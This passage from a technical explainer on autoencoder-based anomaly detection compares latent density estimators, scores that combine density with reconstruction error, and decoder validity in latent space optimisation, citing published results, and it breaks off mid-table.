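*p̂*(*z*) = *k* / (*n V r*ᵈ)

where *V* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. Everything except *r* is constant, so a program can rank inputs by distance and never compute a density. Géron and colleagues did this for the stars in 47 Tucanae, using the average distance to ten neighbours.

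In the two-cluster example with 1,000 training codes, the tenth-nearest code is about 1.8 away from 0 and about 0.01 away from a cluster centre. The method separates these two cases without needing the number of clusters as an input. It can still fail for small groups. If a valid type of input has only six training examples and *k* is 10, at least four of the neighbours must be of other types, so the distance may be large.

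It also applies the same standard everywhere. If codes are about 0.01 apart in a tight cluster and about 0.5 apart in a loose one, a new code 0.5 from the edge of the tight cluster is unusual, while a code 0.5 from its neighbours in the loose cluster is ordinary, even though the distances are equal.

The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a code's local density with that of its neighbours. A code's local density is 1 divided by the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours. If a neighbour is closer to the code than to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour, LOF uses the distance between those two neighbours instead, which stops very small distances from dominating. LOF then divides the neighbours' average local density by the code's own. The result is about 1 for the code in the loose cluster and about 50 for the one beside the tight cluster.

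LOF measures whether a code is more isolated than its neighbours, rather than whether its region is sparse. A code among thinly scattered training codes can therefore score close to 1, even though the decoder had few training examples there.

### What more latent dimensions do

The two-cluster example has one dimension, whereas many autoencoders have codes of dozens or hundreds of numbers. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, calculates how many observations KDE needs in *d* dimensions to match its accuracy with 100 observations in one. For a smooth density, ignoring constants, it needs 100 to the power (*d* + 4)/5, which is 1,585 observations for four dimensions, 63,096 for eight and about 250 trillion for 32. The star study used four-number codes and 40,000 simulated stars, which is more than enough by this estimate.

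The best bandwidth for a kernel density estimate shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(*d*+4)), where *n* is the number of codes and *d* is their dimension. Halving it therefore takes 2^(*d*+4) times as many codes, which is 256 times as many in four dimensions and about 69 billion times as many in 32. For points spread evenly through a cube, the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks no faster than *n*^(−1/*d*), so halving it takes 16 times as many points in four dimensions and more than 4 billion times as many in 32. Distances also become more alike as the dimension grows. Two random draws from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart, give or take 1, which leaves little difference between a near neighbour and a far one.

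In a latent space with many dimensions, a kernel density estimate (KDE) can depend on only a few nearby points. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, simulated 164 points drawn from a Gaussian in 51 dimensions. With a bandwidth of 3, many points contributed to each estimate. With a bandwidth of 0.9, close to the value that minimises mean squared error, a few nearest points supplied most of the total, and the estimate varied greatly with the sample. Their theory predicts this change at a bandwidth of about 1.37. Below that, the log of the estimate depends, to a first approximation, only on the distance to the nearest point, so KDE ranks inputs much as that distance would.

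These figures assume that the codes spread out in every dimension. If the codes lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, neighbour distances shrink faster as samples are added, and the problem is milder than the length of the code suggests.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network *f* that learns to turn the training codes into samples from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density *q*. The density of a code then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

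*p*(*z*) = *q*(*f*(*z*)) · |det ∂*f*/∂*z*|

The determinant corrects for stretching. If the codes follow a Gaussian centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the flow learns *f*(*z*) = *z*/2. The standard Gaussian density at 0 is 0.40 and the slope of *f* is ½, so the density of the code 0 is 0.20. To score a new code, the program passes it through the network once and multiplies the standard Gaussian density of the result by the determinant. Designers choose layers whose determinants are quick to compute.

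Duarte and colleagues recommend this approach for autoencoders, because a Gaussian fits their codes poorly. Flows have difficulty with separate clusters, since a continuous, invertible map must turn one connected bell curve into two lumps. In the two-cluster example, *f*(0) = 0 by symmetry, where *q* is 0.40, so reaching the true log density of −18.2 requires a slope of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A network whose slope never fell below 0.001 would give the middle a log density of at least −7.8. That is low enough to reject the input, but the density is still tens of thousands of times too high. When clusters lie closer together, such errors can leave a region of moderate density between them.

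Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, found that training a flow for longer can make it worse at detecting anomalies. They fitted flows to the features of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as anomalies. The AUROC fell from 0.961 after one pass through the training data to 0.844 after about a thousand. Training raised the density of both normal images and anomalies, and the gap between them narrowed long before the loss on held-out normal images began to rise. The usual rule of stopping when that loss rises therefore doesn't help, and the best stopping point depended on the anomalies. They settled on a single pass for every experiment.

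The results also depended on how much the anomalies differed from the normal data. With ImageNet as the normal data and one of the two classifiers, the flow had an AUROC of 0.982 on images of textures, compared with 0.904 for the best rival method. The flow did worse than the best rival on photographs of plants and animals from classes absent from ImageNet (0.818 against 0.964) and on photographs of places (0.725 against 0.919).

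Some evidence suggests that flows beat simpler models on autoencoder outputs too. *VAN-AD* (2026) looks for anomalies in time series with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. Adding a flow to its scores improved detection more than adding KDE or a Gaussian mixture, which helped only slightly. Another option is an autoregressive model, which predicts each number in the code from the numbers before it and need not be invertible. *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection* (Abati, Porrello and colleagues, 2018) trains one jointly with the autoencoder.

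### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the Gaussian noise *ε* in a noisy code *z*ₜ = *α*ₜ*z* + *σ*ₜ*ε*, where *z* is the original code. The share of noise in the mixture rises from almost none at *t* = 0 to almost all at *t* = 1. Dividing the predicted noise by −*σ*ₜ gives an estimate of the score *s*(*z*, *t*), the direction in which the log density of the noisy codes rises fastest.

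The score defines a smooth path from any code to a point in a standard Gaussian, with no randomness along the way. In the version that Järve and colleagues use, the path obeys the probability-flow equation

d*z*/d*t* = −½ *g*(*t*)² [*z* + *s*(*z*, *t*)]

where *g*(*t*) sets how fast the noise grows. Neighbouring paths spread apart or draw together, and the log density of the code equals the log density of its endpoint plus the total spreading along the path:

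log *p*(*z*₀) = log *p*_T(*z*_T) + ∫ ∇·*v* d*t*

Here *v* is the right-hand side of the probability-flow equation, and its divergence, ∇·*v*, measures the spreading. This is the change-of-variables correction of a flow, applied in many small steps. The network no longer has to be invertible, but scoring becomes slow. Järve and colleagues use 50 steps with four network calls each, and estimate the divergence from random vectors.

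Earlier work had found that densities computed on pixels detect anomalies badly. To test whether the problem was density itself or the use of pixels, Järve and colleagues trained diffusion models on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes just before its output. Unlike an autoencoder's codes, these numbers have no decoder, and the classifier learned them to tell classes apart. The researchers trained separate models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred categories) and ImageNet-200. Training took over three hours on one graphics processor for each CIFAR set and about 19 hours for ImageNet-200.

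They derived three scores from each model. The exact likelihood is the full log density from the equation above. The prior likelihood keeps only its first term, the density of the path's endpoint, on the reasoning that an anomaly should end up in a less probable part of the Gaussian. The top-*K* diffusion loss is a prediction error rather than a density. To compute it, they add the maximum amount of noise to the features and measure how well the network predicts that noise given each of the classifier's five most probable classes in turn. If one class gives a much smaller error than the others, the input counts as normal. An ordinary autoencoder has no classes, so only the two likelihoods apply to it directly.

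The tests came from OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides anomalies into "near" ones, which are photographs similar to the training data, and "far" ones, such as textures and digits. The table lists average AUROCs, including those for nearest-neighbour distance, the strongest simple alternative, and for three basic density models that Järve and colleagues fitted to the same features.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
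|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Prior likelihood | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Top-*K* diffusion loss | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
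| KDE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion densities come close to the best methods, which supports the idea that estimating density over pixels was much of the problem. The AUROCs of 0.869 and 0.731 in the first section come from the exact likelihood, for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the reverse. The averages over three runs were 0.8645 and 0.7312. In the second case, even the held-out normal images had lower densities than the training images, which Järve and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

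On ImageNet-200, the exact likelihood is barely better than chance and does worse than a single Gaussian that ignores all correlations between features. One suggested explanation is that the network was too small to learn 200 classes. Giving the network the class label lowered the exact likelihood's AUROC on near anomalies from 0.522 to 0.500. After 59 passes through the data, the prior likelihood had begun to separate anomalies but the exact likelihood had not, because the network learns the noisiest levels first.

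Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators detect anomalies better, but the table supports this only in part. The mixture can represent everything the single Gaussian can, yet it did worse in five of the six columns. Nearest-neighbour distance, which requires no training, beat all three diffusion scores in every column. KDE's poor results are also odd, since Biroli and Mézard's theory suggests that in 512 dimensions it should rank inputs much as a nearest-neighbour search does. One likely reason is that the standard nearest-neighbour method first scales feature vectors to length 1, the same step that fixed the Mahalanobis distance's poor results.

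### The prior, the aggregate posterior and the holes between them

For a variational autoencoder, the prior might seem to make all this unnecessary, but the density that matters for the check is that of the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes obtained by encoding the whole training set. The encoder gives each training input *x*ᵢ a small bell curve *q*(*z*|*x*ᵢ), and the aggregate posterior is their average:

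*q*(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *q*(*z*|*x*ᵢ)

The aggregate posterior is a kernel density estimate in which the encoder sets the width of each kernel. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that computing it usually takes too much computation, because the sum runs over the whole training set. This is a serious obstacle if the sum must be recomputed throughout training, but scoring one input at a time takes no more computation than ordinary KDE.

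The prior and the aggregate posterior can differ greatly. A "hole" is a region where the prior is high and the aggregate posterior is close to zero. The clusters at −0.95 and +0.95 in the first section had a shallow hole between them, at 0. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that the decoder almost never receives codes from such regions in training.

*A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (Aneja, Schwing and colleagues, 2020) attributes the holes mainly to priors too simple to match the codes, and reports that codes drawn from holes decode to corrupted images. Its remedy, which also yields a density estimate, trains a classifier *D* to tell codes drawn from the aggregate posterior from codes drawn from the prior. Then *D*/(1 − *D*) approximates the ratio *q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*), and multiplying it by the prior gives an estimate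 of *q*(*z*) without a sum over the training set. At the hole between the clusters at −0.95 and +0.95, the ideal classifier would output about 0.036, for a ratio of about 0.04. On pictures of faces, sampling from the corrected prior lowered FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 48.1 for a standard variational autoencoder to 41.3. Reconstructions of real faces scored 36.0, so the correction closed a little over half the gap between generated images and reconstructions.

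A model can have no holes because its codes carry almost no information. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found no holes in standard variational autoencoders for text, but these models are prone to "posterior collapse". In this failure, the encoder gives every sentence nearly the same bell curve as the prior, so the codes match the prior. The paper did find holes in models that used existing methods for preventing this collapse.

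The aggregate posterior would be a good detector if anomalies tended to land in holes. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, argue that they do if the latent space is bounded. They trained a variational autoencoder on the digits 0 and 1, with its codes confined to the surface of a sphere. The two digits formed separate clusters, and the codes for images of the digit 9 crowded into the gap between them. An ordinary encoder has an unbounded latent space and may place an anomaly far outside the normal codes or among them.

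One study used a proxy because estimating the aggregate posterior seemed impractical. The method draws several codes for the same input, decodes each one, and measures how much the reconstruction likelihood varies. The reasoning is that neighbouring codes in a hole in the latent space decode to very different outputs. With a bounded encoder, this indicator had an AUROC of 0.918 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with 0.611 for the marginal likelihood of an ordinary variational autoencoder. Forcing the decoder to be smoother, which removes such jumps, made detection worse. This fits the study's explanation, but the likelihood of a badly reconstructed input also changes quickly from one code to the next, so high variation does not by itself show that the code lies in a hole.

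### When the encoder discards the difference

These estimators can only use information that the encoder keeps. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested this with neural networks that predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index or stiffness. They trained each network without one kind of material, such as nitrides or crystals of a particular shape, and then tried to detect that kind from the network's internal codes. Across 264 combinations of property, network and missing material, every estimator averaged close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.512 for nearest-neighbour distance, 0.526 for LOF, 0.513 for a Mahalanobis method, 0.518 for KDE and 0.520 for a flow.

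To find out why, they trained a classifier directly on labelled codes from normal and missing materials. A real check could not do this, but the classifier's performance indicates how much information the codes contain. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, its average AUROC was 0.60, and close to 1 in some combinations, so the density estimators had failed to detect a usable signal. For the other three properties, the classifier also performed at chance. The materials differed in chemical composition, but the networks had not kept the difference, probably because they could predict the property without it.

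The density scores did better when the shift harmed the predictions. In the 153 combinations where the network made larger errors on the missing materials, the size of that increase explained 45% of the variation in the AUROC of the best distance score. Using the scores to discard unreliable predictions still achieved at most 37% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would have given.

An autoencoder is more likely to keep such differences because it is trained to rebuild the input, but a short code still loses some of them, as it did with the broken thermometer. Even a perfectly accurate density estimate over the codes cannot recover the lost differences.

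## Scores that combine latent density with reconstruction error

Reconstruction error can detect some of the differences that an encoder discards. A continuous encoder whose codes have fewer dimensions than its inputs must map many inputs to the same code. For example, a linear encoder that reduces a 784-pixel image to 32 numbers leaves at least 752 independent ways to change the image without changing its code. An anomaly can therefore have exactly the same code as a normal image.

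The decoder receives only the code, so it returns the same output for all inputs that share a code. That output can match at most one of them, and the rest have a reconstruction error above zero. The code and the residual (the input minus its reconstruction) together determine the input, since adding the residual to the decoder's output gives the input back. Most combined scores keep only the density of the code and the length of the residual.

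### Density as a product of two factors

Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, derived a combined score from a probability model. They assume that a normal input is a point on the decoder's surface, the set of all outputs it can produce, plus noise that pushes it off the surface. The density of an input is its density along the surface times its density perpendicular to the surface.

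To compute the first factor, the program encodes the input *x* as *z*, decodes *z*, and treats the curved surface as flat near the resulting point. The decoder's Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each number in the code, describes this flat patch. Its singular values *s*₁, …, *s*_d are the factors by which the decoder stretches latent space in *d* perpendicular directions, so

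*p*_along = *p*(*z*) / (*s*₁ · *s*₂ · … · *s*_d)

The division corrects for stretching, as the determinant does in a normalising flow, so two inputs with equal latent density can have different densities along the surface.

The second factor depends on the distance *r* from the input to the surface, which is roughly the square root of the reconstruction error. A histogram of this distance over the training set gives its density *h*(*r*). Pidhorskyi and colleagues assume that noise of a given size is equally likely in each of the *k* = *n* − *d* remaining directions, where *n* is the number of values in the input. This spreads *h*(*r*) evenly over a sphere of radius *r*:

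*p*_across = *h*(*r*) / *A*(*r*), with *A*(*r*) = 2π^(*k*/2) *r*^(*k*−1) / Γ(*k*/2)

Here *A* is the area of the sphere and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (The paper prints *r* to the power *k*, which is one power too many for the area.)

In the pipe example, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the log of the product is about −0.1 for the ordinary reading, −100 for the overheating pipe and −400 for the broken thermometer. A single threshold therefore rejects both faults.

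The factors balance less well for large inputs. For a 784-pixel image and a 16-number code that follows a standard Gaussian, doubling the distance *r* from the surface lowers the log of *p*_across by about 532, apart from the change in the histogram term. Moving the code from a typical distance of 4 from the centre to a distance of 8 lowers the log latent density by only 24. If some normal images are twice as far from the surface as others, this ordinary variation hides almost any difference in latent density.

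Pidhorskyi and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, later applied the score to variational autoencoders on 40 tabular datasets, most with far fewer values per input than an image, and it did not perform well. It was also slow because each input needs its own Jacobian. Scoring took 57 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 seconds for plain reconstruction error.

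### The Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model

The Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model (DAGMM; Zong and colleagues, 2018) adds the reconstruction error to the latent code as an extra number. *Deep Autoencoding GMM-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Acoustic Signals* (Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's steps and uses it to detect faulty industrial fans from their sound.

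The first part, the compression network, is an ordinary autoencoder. It encodes the input as *z*_c, reconstructs the input from *z*_c, and computes one or more measures of the reconstruction error, *z*_r. For the fans, *z*_r was the Euclidean distance between input and output. The network then joins *z*_c and *z*_r into one vector, *z* = [*z*_c, *z*_r].

The second part, the estimation network, takes *z* and outputs the input's share in each of the *K* components of a Gaussian mixture. The shares are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Fitting a mixture ordinarily requires recalculating these shares repeatedly, but the network predicts them in one step, which allows joint training with the autoencoder.

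From the shares *γ*ᵢₘ of a batch of *N* training inputs, the program computes each component's weight, mean and covariance:

*w*ₘ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *γ*ᵢₘ

*μ*ₘ = Σᵢ *γ*ᵢₘ *z*ᵢ / Σᵢ *γ*ᵢₘ

*C*ₘ = Σᵢ *γ*ᵢₘ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*ₘ)(*z*ᵢ − *μ*ₘ)ᵀ / Σᵢ *γ*ᵢₘ

An input's anomaly score is its energy, the negative log density under this mixture:

*E*(*z*) = −log Σₘ *w*ₘ *N*(*z*; *μ*ₘ, *C*ₘ)

Training minimises the average reconstruction error, plus *λ*₁ times the average energy, plus *λ*₂ times a penalty equal to the sum of 1/variance over every coordinate of every component. After training, the check rejects inputs whose energy exceeds a threshold.

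Suppose there is one component, in which the code has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error distance has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. The two are uncorrelated. An input with a code of 0 and an error distance of 0.5 is six standard deviations from the mean, so its energy is 18 above the minimum. An input with a code of 6 and an error distance of 0.2 has the same energy. An input that the network rebuilds perfectly has an error distance of 0, which is four standard deviations below the mean and adds 8 to its energy. Unlike a threshold on the error, DAGMM can therefore flag an input for being unusually easy to rebuild, as blank images are.

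The penalty is needed because the autoencoder can raise the latent density without improving its reconstructions. If the encoder shrinks every code to a tenth of its size and the decoder enlarges it again, the reconstructions stay the same, but the log density rises by 2.3 for each number in the code. Without the penalty, training could keep shrinking the variances to zero. With a one-number code and one component, the energy and the penalty balance at a variance of 2*λ*₂/*λ*₁, which is 0.1 if *λ*₁ is 0.1 and *λ*₂ is 0.005.

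The penalty depends only on the variance of each coordinate, so it does not prevent strong correlations between coordinates. Two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.9999 incur almost no penalty, but the determinant of their covariance matrix is about 0.0002 and its inverse contains entries of about 5,000. The energy formula uses both the determinant and the inverse, so it becomes unstable as the correlation approaches 1.

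Purohit and colleagues tested a jointly trained autoencoder and mixture model on about ten minutes of sound from each of six fans. The AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.79 when they trained the two separately and 0.66 for reconstruction error alone. They found that the result depended heavily on the number of mixture components and the length of the code, and added a procedure that chooses both from normal data. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from joint training and how much from using reconstruction error as a feature or from the choice of settings.

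### DAGMM in other hands

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing results like these. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (2023) reports that most implementations of DAGMM often produced invalid numbers during training, probably because of the matrix inverse. One published implementation never seemed to converge on any dataset. The paper's final settings started from those of the original DAGMM work, and most alternatives were unstable.

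*Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data* (Datta, Muthiah and Ramakrishnan, 2021) reports ten runs of DAGMM on KDDCup99, a set of network traffic records in which attacks are the anomalies. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught and has a maximum of 1. With five mixture components, F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.97 between runs, with a mean of 0.78. With two, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.75. Some runs matched the original paper's result, so the method can work, but someone without labelled attacks has no direct way to tell a good run from a bad one.

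Some of this spread may come from the data, since Datta and colleagues drew new random training and test sets for each run of their main comparison. But the data can't explain all of it. On the same dataset, the average precision (a measure that needs no threshold) of a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, had a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs, against 0.20 for DAGMM. Over five datasets, DAGMM had the lowest average precision of the seven methods they compared. They had a stake in the comparison, since their own method scored highest, but they used the settings recommended for DAGMM on this dataset.

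In the broadest test, Škvára and colleagues compared 24 methods on the 40 tables, trying up to 100 configurations of each method on each table. DAGMM came second from last, with an average rank of 19.8 (1 is best). It was also second from last when they chose settings without using any known anomalies. They checked their implementations against reference versions where they could, but could not explain the result.

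The same comparison casts some doubt on latent density for data of this kind. A nearest-neighbour search ranked better on average when run on the original values (8.4) than on the codes of a variational autoencoder (11.0). An encoder may gain little by compressing tables with a few dozen columns.

### Comparing an input with its neighbours

A combined score does not require joint training. In 2018, Denouden and colleagues proposed taking an ordinary autoencoder and adding the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error, with a weight on each. The distance is meant to catch anomalies that lie near the decoder's surface but whose codes are far from the training codes.

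Their sum is closely related to the product of densities. If the codes are Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with variance *σ*² in every direction, then up to a constant the negative log density of an input is

*M*²/2 + ‖*x* − *g*(*z*)‖² / (2*σ*²)

where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance. With a *σ* of 0.1, a squared error of 0.01 counts as much as one unit of *M*². The formula assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, however, and Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, found that this is wrong even for handwritten digits.

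Goodge and colleagues trained one autoencoder on images of all ten digits. A reconstruction error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. Errors also varied within a single digit, and an image's error tended to be high when the training images with nearby codes had high errors. The researchers compare this to a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Weekday sensor readings are hard to reconstruct even when nothing is wrong, while a little activity on a Sunday is a warning sign even though it raises the error only slightly.

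Their method, ARES, therefore compares an input with its ten nearest training codes. The local reconstruction score is the input's error minus the median error of these neighbours. An error of 0.1 gives a score of 0.08 if the median is 0.02, and 0.04 if the median is 0.06. The local density score is the local outlier factor, which is also relative to the neighbours. The total score is the reconstruction score plus *α* times the density score, and Goodge and colleagues set *α* to 0.5 throughout as a rule of thumb.

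The two parts help in different situations. With nine digits as normal data and the tenth as the anomaly, the average AUROC was 0.800 for plain reconstruction error and 0.933 for ARES. The density score alone reached 0.932, so reconstruction error added almost nothing. With only one digit as normal data, the reconstruction score alone reached 0.972, the density score 0.916 and their sum 0.979. Density could still catch anomalies that reconstruction error missed. When the normal digit was 8, the network rebuilt many 1s as well as it rebuilt 8s, but most of the 1s had codes far from any training code.

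Across 11 tests on seven datasets, the sum beat both of its parts in eight and was within 0.01 of the better part in the other three. This is a good reason to combine them when nobody knows in advance which will work. DAGMM, which Goodge and colleagues ran without tuning, had a lower AUROC than plain reconstruction error in nine of the 11 tests.

ARES depends on clean training data, though, because it treats every neighbour as normal. In the nine-digit test, its AUROC fell from 0.933 on clean data to 0.684 when anomalies made up 0.5% of the training set, and to 0.524, close to chance, at 1%. Using 500 neighbours instead of ten raised the AUROC at 0.5% to 0.814 but lowered it on clean data to 0.897.

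### Faults that the decoder rebuilds well

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) goes further and drops reconstruction error from the basic score. Its detector, LatAD, trains a variational autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture prior, so that it learns an industrial plant's operating regimes along with the codes. The paper tests LatAD on three industrial test plants that researchers attacked on purpose: WADI, which distributes water; SWaT, which treats water; and HAI, which simulates several linked industrial processes.

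The study calls a fault easy if the average reading of at least one sensor or control signal goes outside its usual range, and hard otherwise. Of the 56 faulty stretches of data in WADI, 19 were hard.

On those 19, one trained model gave an AUROC of 0.43 for reconstruction error and 0.74 for latent density, so the network rebuilt the faults slightly better than normal data. Over five training runs with a somewhat different error score, the averages were 0.475 and 0.694. To check the explanation, the researchers made 1,000 artificial faults by averaging pairs of normal stretches from different regimes. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.08 on these, because the network rebuilt nearly all of them better than real data, while latent density had 0.72. Averaging also smooths out noise, which may partly explain the very low error.

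Adding the two scores made detection worse. On WADI, it cut the AUROC from 0.663 for the latent score alone to 0.494, almost the same as for the error alone. One likely reason is that the error varies much more than the latent score. Each stretch of WADI data consists of 738 numbers, and the latent code has ten. Half the sum of *k* squared standard normal values has a standard deviation of √(*k*/2), which is 19 for 738 values and 2.2 for ten. Ordinary variation in an error score over all 738 numbers would therefore hide differences in the latent score, even if both were correct log densities.

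Over five runs, density beat reconstruction error on HAI (0.802 against 0.695), but error was slightly better on SWaT (0.965 against 0.952), where the hard faults were large deviations. LatAD therefore adds an error score only when it passes a test on normal data. It fits the error score on the first 80% of the normal record, applies it to the rest, and compares the 95th percentile of the scores in the two parts. If the later value is more than 1.5 times the earlier one, LatAD leaves the error score out. This ratio was 5.24 on WADI, where LatAD left the error score out, and 1.17 on HAI and 0.85 on SWaT, where adding it helped.

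#### Why local density did better

The version of LatAD with the best results estimates a separate density for each part of the plant. A stuck valve disturbs only a few nearby sensors. If a latent code of ten numbers summarises all 123 of WADI's sensors and control signals, a drift in three of them barely changes the code. The same drift is a large change in a model of those three and their close neighbours.

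The method finds the parts by grouping signals that move together in the normal data, which gave 45 overlapping groups of 3 to 25 signals on WADI. It fits a full detector to each group and another to the whole plant, then converts each detector's score to the probability of seeing a value that high in normal operation. A statistic called Higher Criticism then measures whether more groups look unusual than chance would explain, with more weight on tightly linked groups. It responds both to one very unusual group and to many mildly unusual ones.

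On the hard faults, replacing the single global density with combined group scores raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.796 on WADI, from 0.811 to 0.849 on HAI and from 0.960 to 0.969 on SWaT. Simply summing the group scores gave 0.747 on WADI, so about half the gain there came from splitting the plant into groups and the rest from the method of combining their scores. The researchers developed that method on these same three plants and say it needs testing on others.

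The evidence is strongest on HAI, where the hard faults came from 26 separate attacks and LatAD beat the next-best method by a statistically significant 0.09. On WADI, its lead over Isolation Forest, which isolates unusual points with random splits, was not clearly distinguishable from zero. With a stricter definition of a hard fault, Isolation Forest scored slightly higher there (0.710 against 0.697).

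### The weight that normal data cannot supply

Adding two scores requires deciding how much each should count. Part of this can be done with normal data, by using each score's average and spread to put both on the same scale. The scale matters for a rule such as ARES's *α* of 0.5. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared error by 65,025 but leaves the local outlier factor unchanged, so this density score would have almost no influence.

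Normal data alone cannot be used to choose the weights in a combined score, because the best weights depend on which score the anomalies raise. Suppose that, after rescaling, the density and error scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution on normal data, and that the check may reject 5% of normal inputs. If anomalies add 3 to the error score and nothing to the density score, a check on the error alone catches 91% of them, a sum with equal weights catches 68%, and a check on density alone catches 5%. If the normal data are the same but the anomalies instead add 3 to the density score and nothing to the error score, a check on density alone catches 91% and a check on the error alone catches 5%.

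Setting a separate threshold for each score, as in the star study, avoids adding them. In this example, rejecting an input when either score is too high catches 86% of each kind of anomaly. But someone still has to divide the 5% false-alarm rate between the two thresholds, and an even split is again a guess about the anomalies.

The methods described here make that guess in different places. The product of densities takes its weight from the noise model, so the weight is right only if the noise model is right and the anomalies resemble data to which it assigns low probability. DAGMM learns the relative scale of code and error from normal data, but the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ in its training loss still have to be chosen. Datta and colleagues, who also train an autoencoder and a density model together, found it hard to determine the best weights for the two losses without labels, so they trained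 on the density loss only in alternate batches. LatAD's test on held-out normal data can show that an error score is unstable, but a stable error score may still miss every fault. The test made the right choice on WADI, HAI and SWaT, which is encouraging, but these are only three cases.

Labelled anomalies can help in choosing *α*. ARES did best with an *α* of 0.5 when one digit was the normal data and with an *α* of 1 when nine digits were, but Goodge and colleagues could only know this because they had labelled anomalies. In the nine-digit test, an *α* of 0.1 would have lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.881.

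A few labelled anomalies may not be enough, however. Škvára and colleagues varied how many they used to choose each method's settings. With very few, many methods did worse than with settings chosen on normal data alone, probably because the settings fitted the handful of examples too closely. On photographs, one adversarially trained network had the worst average AUROC of 12 methods (0.50) when no anomalies were available and the best (0.73) when half of all the anomalies were.

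## When a code in a sparse region gives a bad output

Most of the AUROCs cited so far measure how well a score separates anomalies from normal inputs. The check is meant to stop bad outputs, so it also matters whether codes in sparse regions decode badly. Several studies have tested this, but mostly with codes that did not come from encoding an input.

An encoded code is what the encoder returns for a real input, as with the stars in 47 Tucanae. A sampled code is drawn at random, either from the prior or from a second model fitted to the training codes. A searched code is found by optimisation in latent space, where the goal is a code whose decoded object scores well on some measure.

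The origin of a code also changes what counts as a bad output. If the code was sampled or found by search, there is no input to compare the output with, so researchers ask whether the output is valid or looks realistic. If the code came from encoding an input, the output must also match that input.

### Searched codes: molecules and equations

A chemist may want the molecule that scores highest on some property, such as how strongly it binds to a protein. A program can't improve a molecule in small steps, because there is nothing halfway between a carbon atom and a nitrogen atom. Latent space optimisation searches over codes instead. The program encodes several hundred molecules with known scores and fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the code. It then picks the most promising code, decodes it, measures the result and refits the model.

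Latent space optimization often ends at codes that decode to invalid objects. In *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024) looked for a score that would identify such codes in advance. They used 22 variational autoencoders. Nine encoded arithmetic expressions, where "sin(x) + x" is valid and "sin(xxx)" is not. Nine encoded molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which many strings describe no molecule. The other four used SELFIES, a notation in which every string describes a molecule, so "valid" meant passing a set of 91 alerts for unsuitable drug candidates.

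To test the scores, the researchers drew codes from the training data, from the standard Gaussian prior and from a much wider Gaussian, then decoded them and checked which outputs were valid. The AUROC here is the probability that a valid code scores better than an invalid one. These test codes were sampled rather than found by a search, so the researchers ran searches separately.

Their own score, the Latent Exploration Score (LES), uses only the decoder. They compared it with five others:

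| Score | What it measures | Average AUROC | Range over 22 models | Valid share in real searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LES | How little the decoder's output changes around the code | 0.93 | 0.75–1.00 | 62% |
| Likelihood | Probability the decoder gives to its most likely output | 0.91 | 0.70–0.98 | 59% |
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among plausible versions of the decoder | 0.88 | 0.33–0.99 | 64% |
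| Polarity | As LES, but before the decoder's scores become probabilities | 0.78 | 0.35–0.99 | not tested |
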